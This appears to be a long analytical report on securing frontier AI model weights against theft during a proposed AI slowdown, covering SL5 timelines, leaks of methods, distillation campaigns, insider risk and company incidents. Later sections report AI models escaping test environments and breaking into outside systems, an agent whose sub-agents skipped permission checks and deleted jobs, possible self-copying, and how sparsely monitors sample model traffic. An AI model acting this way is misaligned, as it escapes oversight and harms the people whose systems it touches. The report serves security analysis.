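Harris and Harris warned in April 2025 that adding SL5 protection to existing data centers would probably be impossible, because builders have to plan for shielding and the safe placement of equipment from the start. An AI security expert told them that SL5 would almost certainly need entirely new buildings. Edouard Harris told Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that the country could end up with dozens of "stranded assets".

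In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on securing weights, is less certain that upgrades are impossible. He wants a government study to examine, among other things, whether existing sites could be adapted. He also proposes small secure sites that would run models but not train them. These could host a model whose developer discovered after training that it needed strong protection.

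A pause could use such a site, since the leader would mainly be running a finished model. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's power use, running 100,000 copies on 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 110 megawatts. That is a large data center, but only about 6% of OpenAI's total. The experiments might need four times as many chips, and the draft would also require most of these to be in shielded buildings. A small secure site could therefore protect a paused model, but it would limit how much safety research the model could do.

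### How long SL5 would take

| Source | What it covers | Time | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiergart and colleagues | The option of SL5 | By 2028 or 2029, then up to six months to switch on | Companies begin the slow preparations now |
| Nevo | A national program to create the option | Two to three years | The White House coordinates it |
| RAND's 2024 report, according to Ladish | Some of the research needed for SL5 | Up to five years | None given |
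| Dean | Going from SL3 to SL5 | About 12 months | A top-priority government effort |
| Harris and Harris | SL4 only | At least one and a half to two years | Massive investment |

RAND's five-year estimate, counted from its 2024 report, agrees with the later of the Task Force's two dates, 2029. Dean's estimate is much shorter, at 12 months. In his forecast, the government makes helping a top priority after China has stolen a model, and AI systems are by then better at security than any person. Harris and Harris report that a data center alone can take well over a year to build. If they are right that old ones cannot be upgraded, 12 months would be enough only if a suitable site already existed.

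Dean also polled security professionals at workshops. They generally thought reaching SL5 would require government help, and many expected it to take more than six months even as a top government priority.

The Task Force is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with leading AI companies, according to MATS's *Guy*, a profile of one of its researchers. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that on the current path, SL5 will probably not exist before AI can automate research. Even on Dean's estimate, a leader that was at SL3 when its pause began would need more time to reach SL5 than most Plan C pauses would allow.

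### What a government could add

Nevo argues that competition will not produce SL5. A company suffers only part of the harm that a theft would cause, and it falls behind if it spends heavily on security while its competitors do not. A government could pay for protection or require it of every company. Nevo proposes full-scale secure data centers that the government would own and run together with companies, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

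Governments also have abilities that companies lack. Ladish points out that a company cannot know whether it has reached SL5 until someone as capable as a state tries to break in. Hired testers can't legally threaten employees or plant spies at a supplier. Nevo wants US intelligence agencies and military hackers to test important AI systems by attacking them every three months. Intelligence agencies also know classified eavesdropping methods that the designers of a shielded building would have to plan for. A former military security specialist told Harris and Harris that he would not trust AI chips against a state unless the NSA or CIA had helped design them. The Harrises' company, Gladstone AI, advises the US government, so it may be inclined to favor a large role for the government.

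One reason not to rely on the government to protect weights is its own security record. Ladish notes that Chinese hackers stole 22 million records on federal personnel and plans for the F-35 fighter. He thinks most of the best defenders work for technology companies, which pay more and understand AI systems better. He also worries about a government having exclusive control over such a powerful technology. He therefore favors a partnership in which the government can be held accountable.

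A partnership between the company and the government also suits a slowdown better than government control, because a government that guarded the weights alone could easily take them for a covert project. The two-person rule could extend to institutions, so that neither the company nor the government could remove weights without the other's approval. Under an international agreement, removal might also require the approval of foreign inspectors.

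Under Plan C, a company may get little of this help. It could still isolate its network, limit outbound data and require two people for every operation on the weights, but it would have to rely on private vetting and hired testers. The data limit is probably the best place to start because it needs no new chips or security clearances. It also works against a spy who gets through the vetting, as long as the spy cannot physically carry the weights out.

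## Leaks of methods, outputs and access

The outbound data limit protects the weights because the file is so large, but it can't stop someone from leaking a training method that fits into a few lines of text. At 80 kilobytes per second, one of the limits worked out in the previous section, a kilobyte leaves an enclave in about a hundredth of a second, and an employee can also memorize the method. Even a leader that protected its weights perfectly could lose its lead if a rival learned its methods, trained on its model's outputs, or secretly used the model on the leader's own chips.

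### What counts as a method

In a study of this problem for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such methods algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some insights, such as a better model design or a new way of choosing data, improve the original training. Others apply after that training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. The rest make a finished model cheaper to run or get better answers out of it. The term excludes weights, raw data and widely known techniques.

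An insight's value has little to do with how hard it is to steal. A complete training system may contain tens of thousands of lines of code, but the main idea of the transformer, the design behind most language models, is short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Other insights leak when a company sells a product. Once customers can see that a model reasons before it answers, competitors know that this works and can try to reproduce it. When METR assessed Anthropic, it found some of the company's redactions hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

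Stolen weights give a rival a working model almost at once. A stolen method is no use until the rival has trained a model with it, which takes chips, data and good engineers, but the rival can then use it in every later model too. For example, a company that had stolen reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it could have made each language model it trained more useful.

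### How methods get out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, most of them taken from RAND's earlier work on weights. The six new ones are questioning staff in casual conversation, learning from former employees, spying on offices from outside, spying on them from inside, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and planting training data that makes a model give insights away. The 20 experts they consulted worried most about human spying and careless talk. They also thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, including exposed passwords and former employees.

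In his security forecast for *AI 2027*, Dean says a thief needs about a kilobyte of data a month to keep up with the most important ideas, compared with two terabytes for the weights. He calls this about a million times less data, but by his figures it is two billion times less. He estimated in 2025 that around 1,000 employees of a leading company had broad access to its methods and could probably reproduce them from memory. He thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get some of the methods.

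The two-person rule does little to prevent this, because a spy who has learned a method on the job needs nobody's approval to repeat it. Dean expects companies to cut the number of employees with access to recent secrets to about 200, and later 100. If each has a 0.5% chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy is 63% among 200 people and 39% among 100. A company would have to limit access to about 20 people to lower that chance to 10%.

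Departing staff can pass on methods without being spies. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, bans most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. Even if the new employer doesn't ask for secrets, researchers remember which experiments failed. A pause could make this worse, since people who want to build stronger models would have a reason to leave for a company that is still building them. Their knowledge would also stay current for longer if the leader had stopped developing new methods.

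RAND's five levels of protection for insights match the five classes of attacker described earlier. Each level also includes the corresponding measures for protecting weights.

| Level | Examples of what it adds for methods | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intrusion detection; private copies of AI models for internal tests | Minimal |
| 2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff | Minimal |
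| 3 | Formal compartments; monitoring of staff behavior; no personal devices for AI research | Noticeable |
| 4 | Two people needed to open the most sensitive material; travel rules; staff must report relationships | Changes how the company operates |
| 5 | Nobody works in more than one top compartment; government-style vetting; no remote work; housing on site | Severe |

A compartment is a group of people and computers that share one set of secrets. Compartments limit what any one spy can learn, but AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. A company's own AI tools can also undo the separation. For example, a coding assistant with access to all of the company's code might reveal a method to someone without permission to see it.

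The experts disagreed about whether the top levels were worth their cost. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a company could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 but its methods only at level 2. A leader that did this during a slowdown would be betting that methods matter much less than weights.

### How much of AI progress comes from methods

That bet looks worse than it did a few years ago. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which is roughly a threefold gain each year. Developers have also been increasing the computing power used in training about fivefold a year. A threefold gain is 1.6 doublings and a fivefold gain is 2.3, so methods would account for about 40% of the combined growth.

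Kaplan gives them a larger role. He wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities, though he still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated this figure, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

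These claims do not mean that chips have stopped mattering, since researchers need chips to find out which methods work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

By this formula, a rival with as much research labor as the leader but half the computing power would find new methods 73% as fast, or 35% as fast with a tenth of the computing power. A rival that steals a method skips the experiments that led to it, so theft most helps rivals with good engineers but few chips.

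Some methods may be of little use to such a rival because they help much only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each word. The design might make a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient.

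This would protect the leader from a small group but probably not from a leading Chinese laboratory. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 32,000 of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in three months. That is less than 4% of the 860,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese companies had at the end of 2025, by the estimate used earlier.

The final training run is also a small part of the total cost. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing power for the final run of its V3 model, while analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. Some of that hardware served customers and other projects, but much of the rest was used for the kind of experiments that a thief can skip.

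### How distillation works

Distillation uses a strong model, the teacher, to train a weaker one, the student. The rival first gets access to the teacher, often through resellers that hide where requests come from. It sends the teacher many tasks that require the skill it wants, such as fixing software, and saves the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if available. It then discards bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works, and trains the student on the rest. It can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts.

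Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Stanford researchers also used distillation to make Alpaca, training LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model.

In 2026 American companies and agencies described distillation on a far larger scale. The February accusations covered about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Particle News attributes about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax.

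In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses from Claude (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September it had raised its count for Alibaba-linked operators to 151 million exchanges between May and July. These peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of more than 800 per account, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

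Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) reports a total of nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude in five campaigns, while The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports seven campaigns. Some laboratories bought transcripts from resellers that had saved conversations without telling their customers. Others secretly passed their own users' requests to Claude and kept the answers.

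Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes a former head of a Chinese AI company's research institute who calls distillation a common industry technique and the complaints an attempt to hold China back. American agencies have sided with Anthropic. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuses six companies of making distillation the core of their strategy, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge.

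The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025, months before either of those two models. The evidence that Chinese companies collected many answers is much stronger than the evidence of how much those answers improved their models.

### What distillation can and cannot transfer

Distillation works best for skills that show up clearly in answers, such as coding, step-by-step reasoning and using software tools. The student must already be a capable model, because distillation does not replace its original training. If each of the 151 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), they would total about 1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3. The student also learns little about subjects the rival did not ask about.

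The rival also does not learn how the leader trained the teacher. Anthropic warns that the teacher's safeguards are unlikely to carry over to the student. A student that only imitates its teacher will usually stay somewhat less capable, but the rival can train it further with its own reinforcement learning, so the student could surpass the teacher.

A company that sells access to its model can make distillation harder. The agencies advise looking for accounts whose use suddenly jumps to the maximum allowed, and subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. Neither measure is likely to stop a rival that spreads its requests over thousands of accounts, and changing answers could harm honest customers whose use looks suspicious.

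If a leader keeps its strongest model internal, outsiders can get outputs only from its older models. Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how quickly a rival can exploit a model on sale. The agencies say that Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and the only case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class was also distillation.

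The outbound limit also helps protect an internal model's outputs. At four bytes per token, 151 million exchanges of 1,000 tokens come to about 600 gigabytes, which an intruder using the full 80 kilobytes per second would need 87 days to send out. Sending out 150,000 exchanges, the number reported for DeepSeek, would take only about two hours. Once the model is inventing training methods, a single page of its output could be worth more to a rival than a million ordinary answers.

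### Using the model where it sits

An intruder who cannot copy the model may still use it through a stolen account or an insider, as long as the requests look like an employee's normal work. An intruder could also hide extra jobs among those already running on the leader's servers. Either way, the intruder only has to get the results out. Stolen access is already used this way with models on public sale. The Hacker News reports that the distillers used access keys stolen from legitimate companies.

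Even a small share of the leader's capacity could be valuable. Suppose the leader runs 100,000 copies of its model at 30 times human speed, as in the earlier example. A rival that broke in and controlled 0.1% of them would have 100 copies, which could do as much thinking as 3,000 people working around the clock. The rival could test the copies' ideas on its own chips. Unlike a thief with stolen weights, it would also have the newest version of the model for as long as the intrusion lasted.

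The leader can detect a rival's use of its model by recording every request and checking that each job belongs to an approved project. A pause should make these checks easier, because the leader has fewer projects and no customers using the model. Even after the leader cuts off access, the rival keeps whatever it has learned.

If a model copied itself, that would be both unauthorized use and theft. The copy would need enough chips to run on, and it might end up with a rival or under nobody's control. The enclaves and the outbound limit work against a model as they do against a human thief. They protect less well if the model passes on methods instead of its weights, since it may know many methods from its training or its work.

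### What each route does to a pause

The earlier example of a leader with a nine-month lead and a two-month reserve allows a rough comparison of the three kinds of leak. Suppose the rival needs four months to train a model with stolen methods. Suppose distillation doubles the rival's pace until it matches the best model whose outputs it can collect, which is a generous estimate of distillation's effect. Suppose also that secret use of the leader's model speeds the rival up by a quarter for the first four months of the pause, until the leader finds out.

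| What the rival gets | Rival draws level | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 9 | 7 months |
| Secret use of the model for four months | Month 8 | 6 months |
| Outputs of a public model six months behind the leader's best | Month 7.5 | 5.5 months |
| Methods, stolen at month 2 | Month 6 | 4 months |
| Outputs of the leader's best model | Month 4.5 | 2.5 months |
| Weights, stolen at month 2 and in use a month later | Month 3 | 1 month |

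Stealing the weights gives the rival a one-time jump, which does the most harm in a pause this short. Secret use gives it a temporary gain. Distillation narrows the lead steadily as long as the rival can query a better model than its own. In this example, withholding the best model adds three months to the pause.

A single theft of methods also gives a rival a one-time gain, but spies and departing staff can pass on new methods every month. If each new method reached the rival within weeks, the leader would struggle to build a nine-month lead. Its lead would come only from its chips, its data and the time the rival needs for training.

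Methods probably matter most in a slowdown that lasts for years. Weights stolen early lose their value as the permitted level rises, while better methods keep reducing the number of chips a covert project needs. If methods continued to improve threefold each year, the computing power needed to train a given model would fall 81-fold in four years. A project with 1.5% of the world's chips could then train a model that would have needed all of them four years earlier. Methods would probably improve more slowly if researchers ran fewer experiments, and methods that work well only in large runs would help a small project less.

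backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, fears that hidden chips may already be enough to train dangerous models, which would undermine *AI 2040*'s rule that companies publish their research. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ operations covers most of the models it released in 2026, and that its strongest ones may well have used more. A leader can reduce the danger by doing less research on training methods during the slowdown, so that there are fewer new ones to leak.

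## How secure the leading AI companies are

In late 2026 the leading American AI companies were probably at about SL3, the level that should stop criminal groups and lone insiders but not a determined state. This estimate relies heavily on the companies' own statements and informal guesses. Companies keep most details of their security secret to avoid helping thieves, and outsiders have tested only small parts of it.

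### What Anthropic claims

Anthropic has described its protections in more detail than its competitors have. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company said it protects the weights of its strongest models against most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It calls this standard ASL-3, which does not correspond exactly to RAND's SL3. The standard does not cover states that specifically target the company, or the ten or so other groups that Anthropic thinks have a state's resources.

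The company lists ten security controls. It limits how fast data can leave the sensitive parts of its network, and a second employee has to approve any request for access to the weights. Employees' computers run only company-approved programs. Staff need a company device to reach systems that hold weights, and they log in with physical security keys that a fake login page cannot copy. Users of the most powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.

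Some of these controls resemble measures in the draft SL5 standard but are weaker. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, points out that Anthropic enforces its data limit through the network, whereas RAND's SL4 calls for a limit built into hardware. An intruder who took over the network equipment might be able to remove Anthropic's limit. Anthropic doesn't publish the limit, so outsiders cannot work out whether copying the weights would take days or years.

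Anthropic's second risk report, in August, was more pessimistic. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the report's security findings, Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, including itself, can yet protect its weights against states and sophisticated insiders. Anthropic also attached caveats to six of its ten controls, but it redacted the caveats and did not reveal which six controls they applied to.

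The company expects the problem to get harder for three reasons. It keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies, AI is helping attackers faster than defenders can improve, and rivals have more reason to steal the weights as companies close off easier ways to exploit a model, such as distillation. The last reason applies strongly to a pause, because if the leader keeps its best model internal, rivals can't distill it and theft becomes one of the few ways to get its abilities.

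Anthropic publishes its security goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. In the October 2026 version, it aims to make most of a long list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. It also wants to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027. AI systems would search these records for signs of theft or sabotage.

Anthropic has also built small prototypes of a research environment under extreme security, mainly to measure how much such security would slow its work. According to *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of earlier targets, the company postponed the first phase from May to September to work on broader improvements. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had listed the controls it would need and begun to install them, although it had not concentrated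 on physical security.

Those doubts are a bad sign for SL5, since the draft standard depends on an isolated network. But Anthropic also said in October that it would soon run some models in isolated environments, which would suit a leading company that had paused.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic's security standard originally covered theft by its own employees. On May 14, 2025, the company narrowed it to exclude "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model that had to meet the standard.

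Stein-Perlman (2025) criticized the change in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. He argued that the exclusion probably covers many people and also weakens the defense against outsiders. A hacker who takes over an employee's computer or account can do much of what the employee could do, so a company that is vulnerable to many of its insiders is also vulnerable to many hackers. He presumed Anthropic changed the standard because it could not meet the old one.

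Anthropic's own explanation is similar to his. In its February report, Anthropic said that stopping sophisticated insiders and states "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

It is unclear how many people the exclusion covers. In an online debate about the policy, guesses ranged from about 50 to about 3,000. If 0.5% of the people covered were spies, as Dean assumed for staff with access to a leading company's secrets, a group of 50 would have a 22% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 3,000 would contain about 15.

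A spy inside Anthropic would still need a second employee's approval to reach the weights, and a hacker with an insider's password would also need a security key and an approved device. These controls may stop many thefts that Anthropic does not promise to stop. Outsiders can't judge how well the controls work, partly because Anthropic redacted some of its description of the approval rule.

RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) includes protection against a lone insider. By RAND's definition, Anthropic therefore claims less than SL3 protection against its own staff, even though it has adopted some measures that RAND expects only at SL4.

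### What the other companies claim

The other companies have said much less. The table lists the claims that Stein-Perlman examined in August 2025 alongside grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade companies on evidence available up to June 3, 2026. The grades in the table are for the companies' written safety frameworks, which cover more than security.

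| Company | Public position | Stein-Perlman's view in 2025 | Framework grade in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protects against most non-state attackers | Adequate for models of that time, if true | B- |
| OpenAI | Has "sufficiently minimized" the risks | Slightly above SL2, as a guess | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Has implemented SL2 | Credible, but too low | C |
| Meta | Publishes a safety framework | Not assessed | C- |
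| xAI | Can keep out a motivated non-state thief | Very implausible | D |
| Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai | No published framework | Not assessed | D- |
| DeepSeek | No published framework | Not assessed | F |

The security claims that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI made in 2025 may be out of date. Some are also more specific than others. Google DeepMind named a security level, which gives outsiders something to check. OpenAI did not say which attackers it could stop. xAI gave no evidence for its strong claim, which it made on the same day that news outlets reported it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with its chatbot.

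Weight theft matters less for companies that publish their weights, as the main Chinese developers do for most of their models. But if these developers or a Chinese state project obtained a stolen American model, their security would still matter. Stein-Perlman notes that stolen weights could spread further if the thief stored them carelessly.

### What outsiders have checked

The best-known ratings of AI companies are based on the companies' documents. None of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators deals solely with protecting weights, and its experts did not try to break into any company's systems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores reflect whether a company makes a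 commitment, so a company with a detailed plan and poor security could score higher than one with strong security that it does not disclose.

Outsiders have looked more closely at some of Anthropic's other safeguards. ai.rud.is reports that a METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to get around the system that monitors Anthropic's models inside the company. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. METR also reviewed part of the February risk report, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers how close AI is to automating research and does not assess the security of the weights.

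In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but had not done so for the August one. He was also unconvinced that the company could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out of its systems.

Gaps in monitoring make self-copying and secret use of a model harder to detect. Anthropic's monitors examined all of one important category of internal traffic, but only 0.2% of another category in which models could use tools. If they sampled the second category at random, and a misbehaving model needed 100 requests, they would have an 18% chance of examining at least one. With 1,000 requests, the chance would be 86%, though they could still fail to recognize the misbehavior in a request they examined.

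Some activity was not monitored at all. ai.rud.is describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions. It thinks the agent made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If an agent had copied a file instead, Anthropic might not have noticed.

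### Three estimates of the industry's level

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought a few might have begun some SL4 measures, while others were far behind. She said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though she expected companies to stop this. Three months later, Stein-Perlman guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 and accepted Google DeepMind's claim to be at SL2.

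The 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. It counts Anthropic's approved-programs rule as an SL4 measure and Anthropic's network data limit as a step toward an SL4 measure. It also finds some evidence that OpenAI may be doing something similar.

These estimates suggest that the companies gained about one level in a year. At that pace they would reach SL5 in about 2028, the earlier of the Task Force's target dates. But the estimates are informal and come from different people, so part of the apparent improvement may reflect differences in judgment. The higher levels are also much harder to reach, and AI is making attackers of every class more capable.

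### What the incidents exposed

The most direct evidence comes from publicly known security failures. Intruders and careless staff have exposed internal messages, documents, code and access to models, but nobody is known to have taken a frontier company's closely guarded weights.

**Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026.** Anthropic had offered this model, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected organizations. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the key worked for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. An outsider tipped off Anthropic, which contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors could use the model, but they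 did not take weights or customer data or enter the company's core networks. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, probably describing the same incident, says that an unauthorized group gained access to the model on the day its limited release began.

The contractors had secret access, of the kind described in the previous section, through an outside company that Anthropic trusted. Anthropic reacted quickly once it knew, but its own systems had not detected the intrusion. A spy agency with the same access would have been more careful to avoid a tip-off.

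In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty program. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

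The incident shows that a small team with AI agents could get into a leading company's office systems in less than a day. It reveals little about the defenses around the weights, which Anthropic keeps in separate parts of its network. The stolen data could still help a later attacker. Salary records might reveal which employees have money problems, and internal messages might contain training methods or the names of people with access to the weights.

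In October 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives, TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested*. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed weights, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, an insider went beyond their permitted access and could have recorded plans or training methods. That is difficult to prevent with controls on weight files alone.

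*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. Anthropic accidentally disclosed information twice in March 2026. A misconfigured website system revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and the company later exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. Thiergart also mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design.

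The companies' own models caused another group of incidents. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes models from OpenAI and Anthropic getting out of tests and breaking into other organizations' systems. In Anthropic's case, an outside company had set up the test environment wrongly, so the models had internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Anthropic found its three incidents only after the OpenAI incidents prompted it to review 141,006 test runs.

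There is no sign that any of these models copied its weights. But the companies had meant to confine the models, and one wrong setting was enough to make the confinement fail. The Office of Rep. Casar has complained that Anthropic did not fully answer questions about the incidents, including which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. Knowing which systems would help outsiders judge whether such a model could get to its own weights.

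### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. None appears to have become public by early December 2026. The weights of LLaMA and an old Mistral model did leak, but in each case the developer had given them to outsiders, one of whom passed them on.

Public silence is weak evidence that no theft has taken place. A state that stole weights to build its own AI would keep quiet, since the victim would otherwise improve its security and might end its pause. The victim might not know about the theft, since intruders can stay hidden for years and the leading models of 2026 have existed for only months. A company that did find out might say nothing for commercial reasons, or because a government asked it to protect an investigation.

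Past incidents also suggest that companies do not reliably detect intrusions themselves. Anthropic learned of the unauthorized access to Mythos Preview from a tip, and OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own models only after the victim disclosed it.

A simple calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose someone thinks there was a 30% chance that a state stole a frontier model's weights during 2026, and that only one such theft in ten would become public within the year. After a year with no public case, the probability of a theft is

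(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 28%

The absence of publicly known thefts lowers the starting estimate of 30% by two percentage points. If half of all thefts became public, the estimate would fall to 18%. The 30% and the disclosure rates are illustrative, but the conclusion holds for any starting estimate as long as most thefts stay secret.

Until recently, states may also have preferred not to risk their best spies and hacking tools on stealing weights, because Chinese companies could instead collect millions of answers from Claude and train on them. If so, the lack of known thefts may reflect how little states have tried, and they could try harder once models can automate research.

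### The gap at each stage of a slowdown

Different stages of a slowdown need different levels of security, and the gap widens quickly as AI takes over research.

| Stage | Level needed | Gap in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI contributes little to research | SL3 | Small for the best companies, apart from insiders |
| AI automates research and a Plan C pause begins | SL5 according to Greenblatt; about SL4 in Anthropic's recommendation | One or two levels |
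| The last years of a ten-year slowdown | At least SL5, with protection against the company's own government | Two levels or more, but with years to close it |

The leading companies are already leaving the first stage, since AI does a growing share of their research. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large teams of top researchers, or greatly speed it up, as soon as early 2027. Its main security improvements are not due until July 2027, and the SL5 Task Force hopes to make SL5 available in 2028 or 2029. If these dates are right, a leading company could have a model that is a top-priority target for theft one to two years before SL5 is available.

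A Plan C pause might fall entirely within that period. Nobody has published a good estimate of how long SL3 would hold against such an operation. If it had a 10% chance of holding for two years, the chance of a theft in the first eight months would be 54% by the formula used earlier for SL5, compared with 3% to 7% at Greenblatt's SL5. Those are the months in which a theft would shorten the pause of a leader with a nine-month lead. The risk could be higher, because a state could break in before the pause and wait for the model it wanted.

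Anthropic has already been in a similar position on a smaller scale. In August 2026 it disclosed "Model 2", an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. It had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On a test of whether AI could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, according to Mowshowitz. Rivals could not buy access to Model 2, and Anthropic said its own security could not keep out a determined state.

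*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends starting with models like this one. Companies would list all their internal models, identify those more dangerous than anything they sell, and protect these well enough to stop a standard state operation. That would be about SL4 for a few models instead of the whole company. OpenAI's framework has a similar principle, but only for models that reach or are about to reach its "Critical" threshold. Protecting fewer models would cost less, and a paused leader might have only one that needed such protection.

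### What would change the estimate

The best evidence of stronger security would be a serious attack that failed, which would be much more informative than another policy document. A company could invite a government team with state-level skills to try to steal its weights, as Nevo has proposed, and publish the result without the technical details. It would also be encouraging if Anthropic's security standard covered insider threats again, or if any leading company moved its best model to an isolated site where hardware limits how much data can leave.

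A watermarked copy of a company's weights on a rival's servers would be nearly conclusive evidence of theft. A Chinese model that shared Claude's unusual behaviors would be much weaker evidence, because distillation can also transfer them. An unexplained jump in a rival's abilities would be ambiguous too, since the rival might have found a better method or stolen one.

New reporting rules could make a lack of reported thefts stronger evidence that none occurred. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) classed the unauthorized removal of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident". If the law required companies to disclose such incidents promptly, and they detected and disclosed nine thefts in ten, a year without a report would lower the 30% estimate in the earlier example to 4%. A disclosure rule alone would not achieve this, because companies can report only the thefts they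 detect.

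## Keeping a slowdown going when theft cannot be ruled out

The leading AI companies cannot yet keep out a determined state, so a plan for slowing down also has to work after a theft. Researchers have proposed controlling the chips a thief would need, publishing training methods so that nobody has to steal them, threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, and preparing a response. Controlling chips and publishing training methods require an agreement between the United States and China and years of preparation. These two measures could help under Plan A and perhaps Plan B, but not when one company pauses for a few months.

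### Tracking chips

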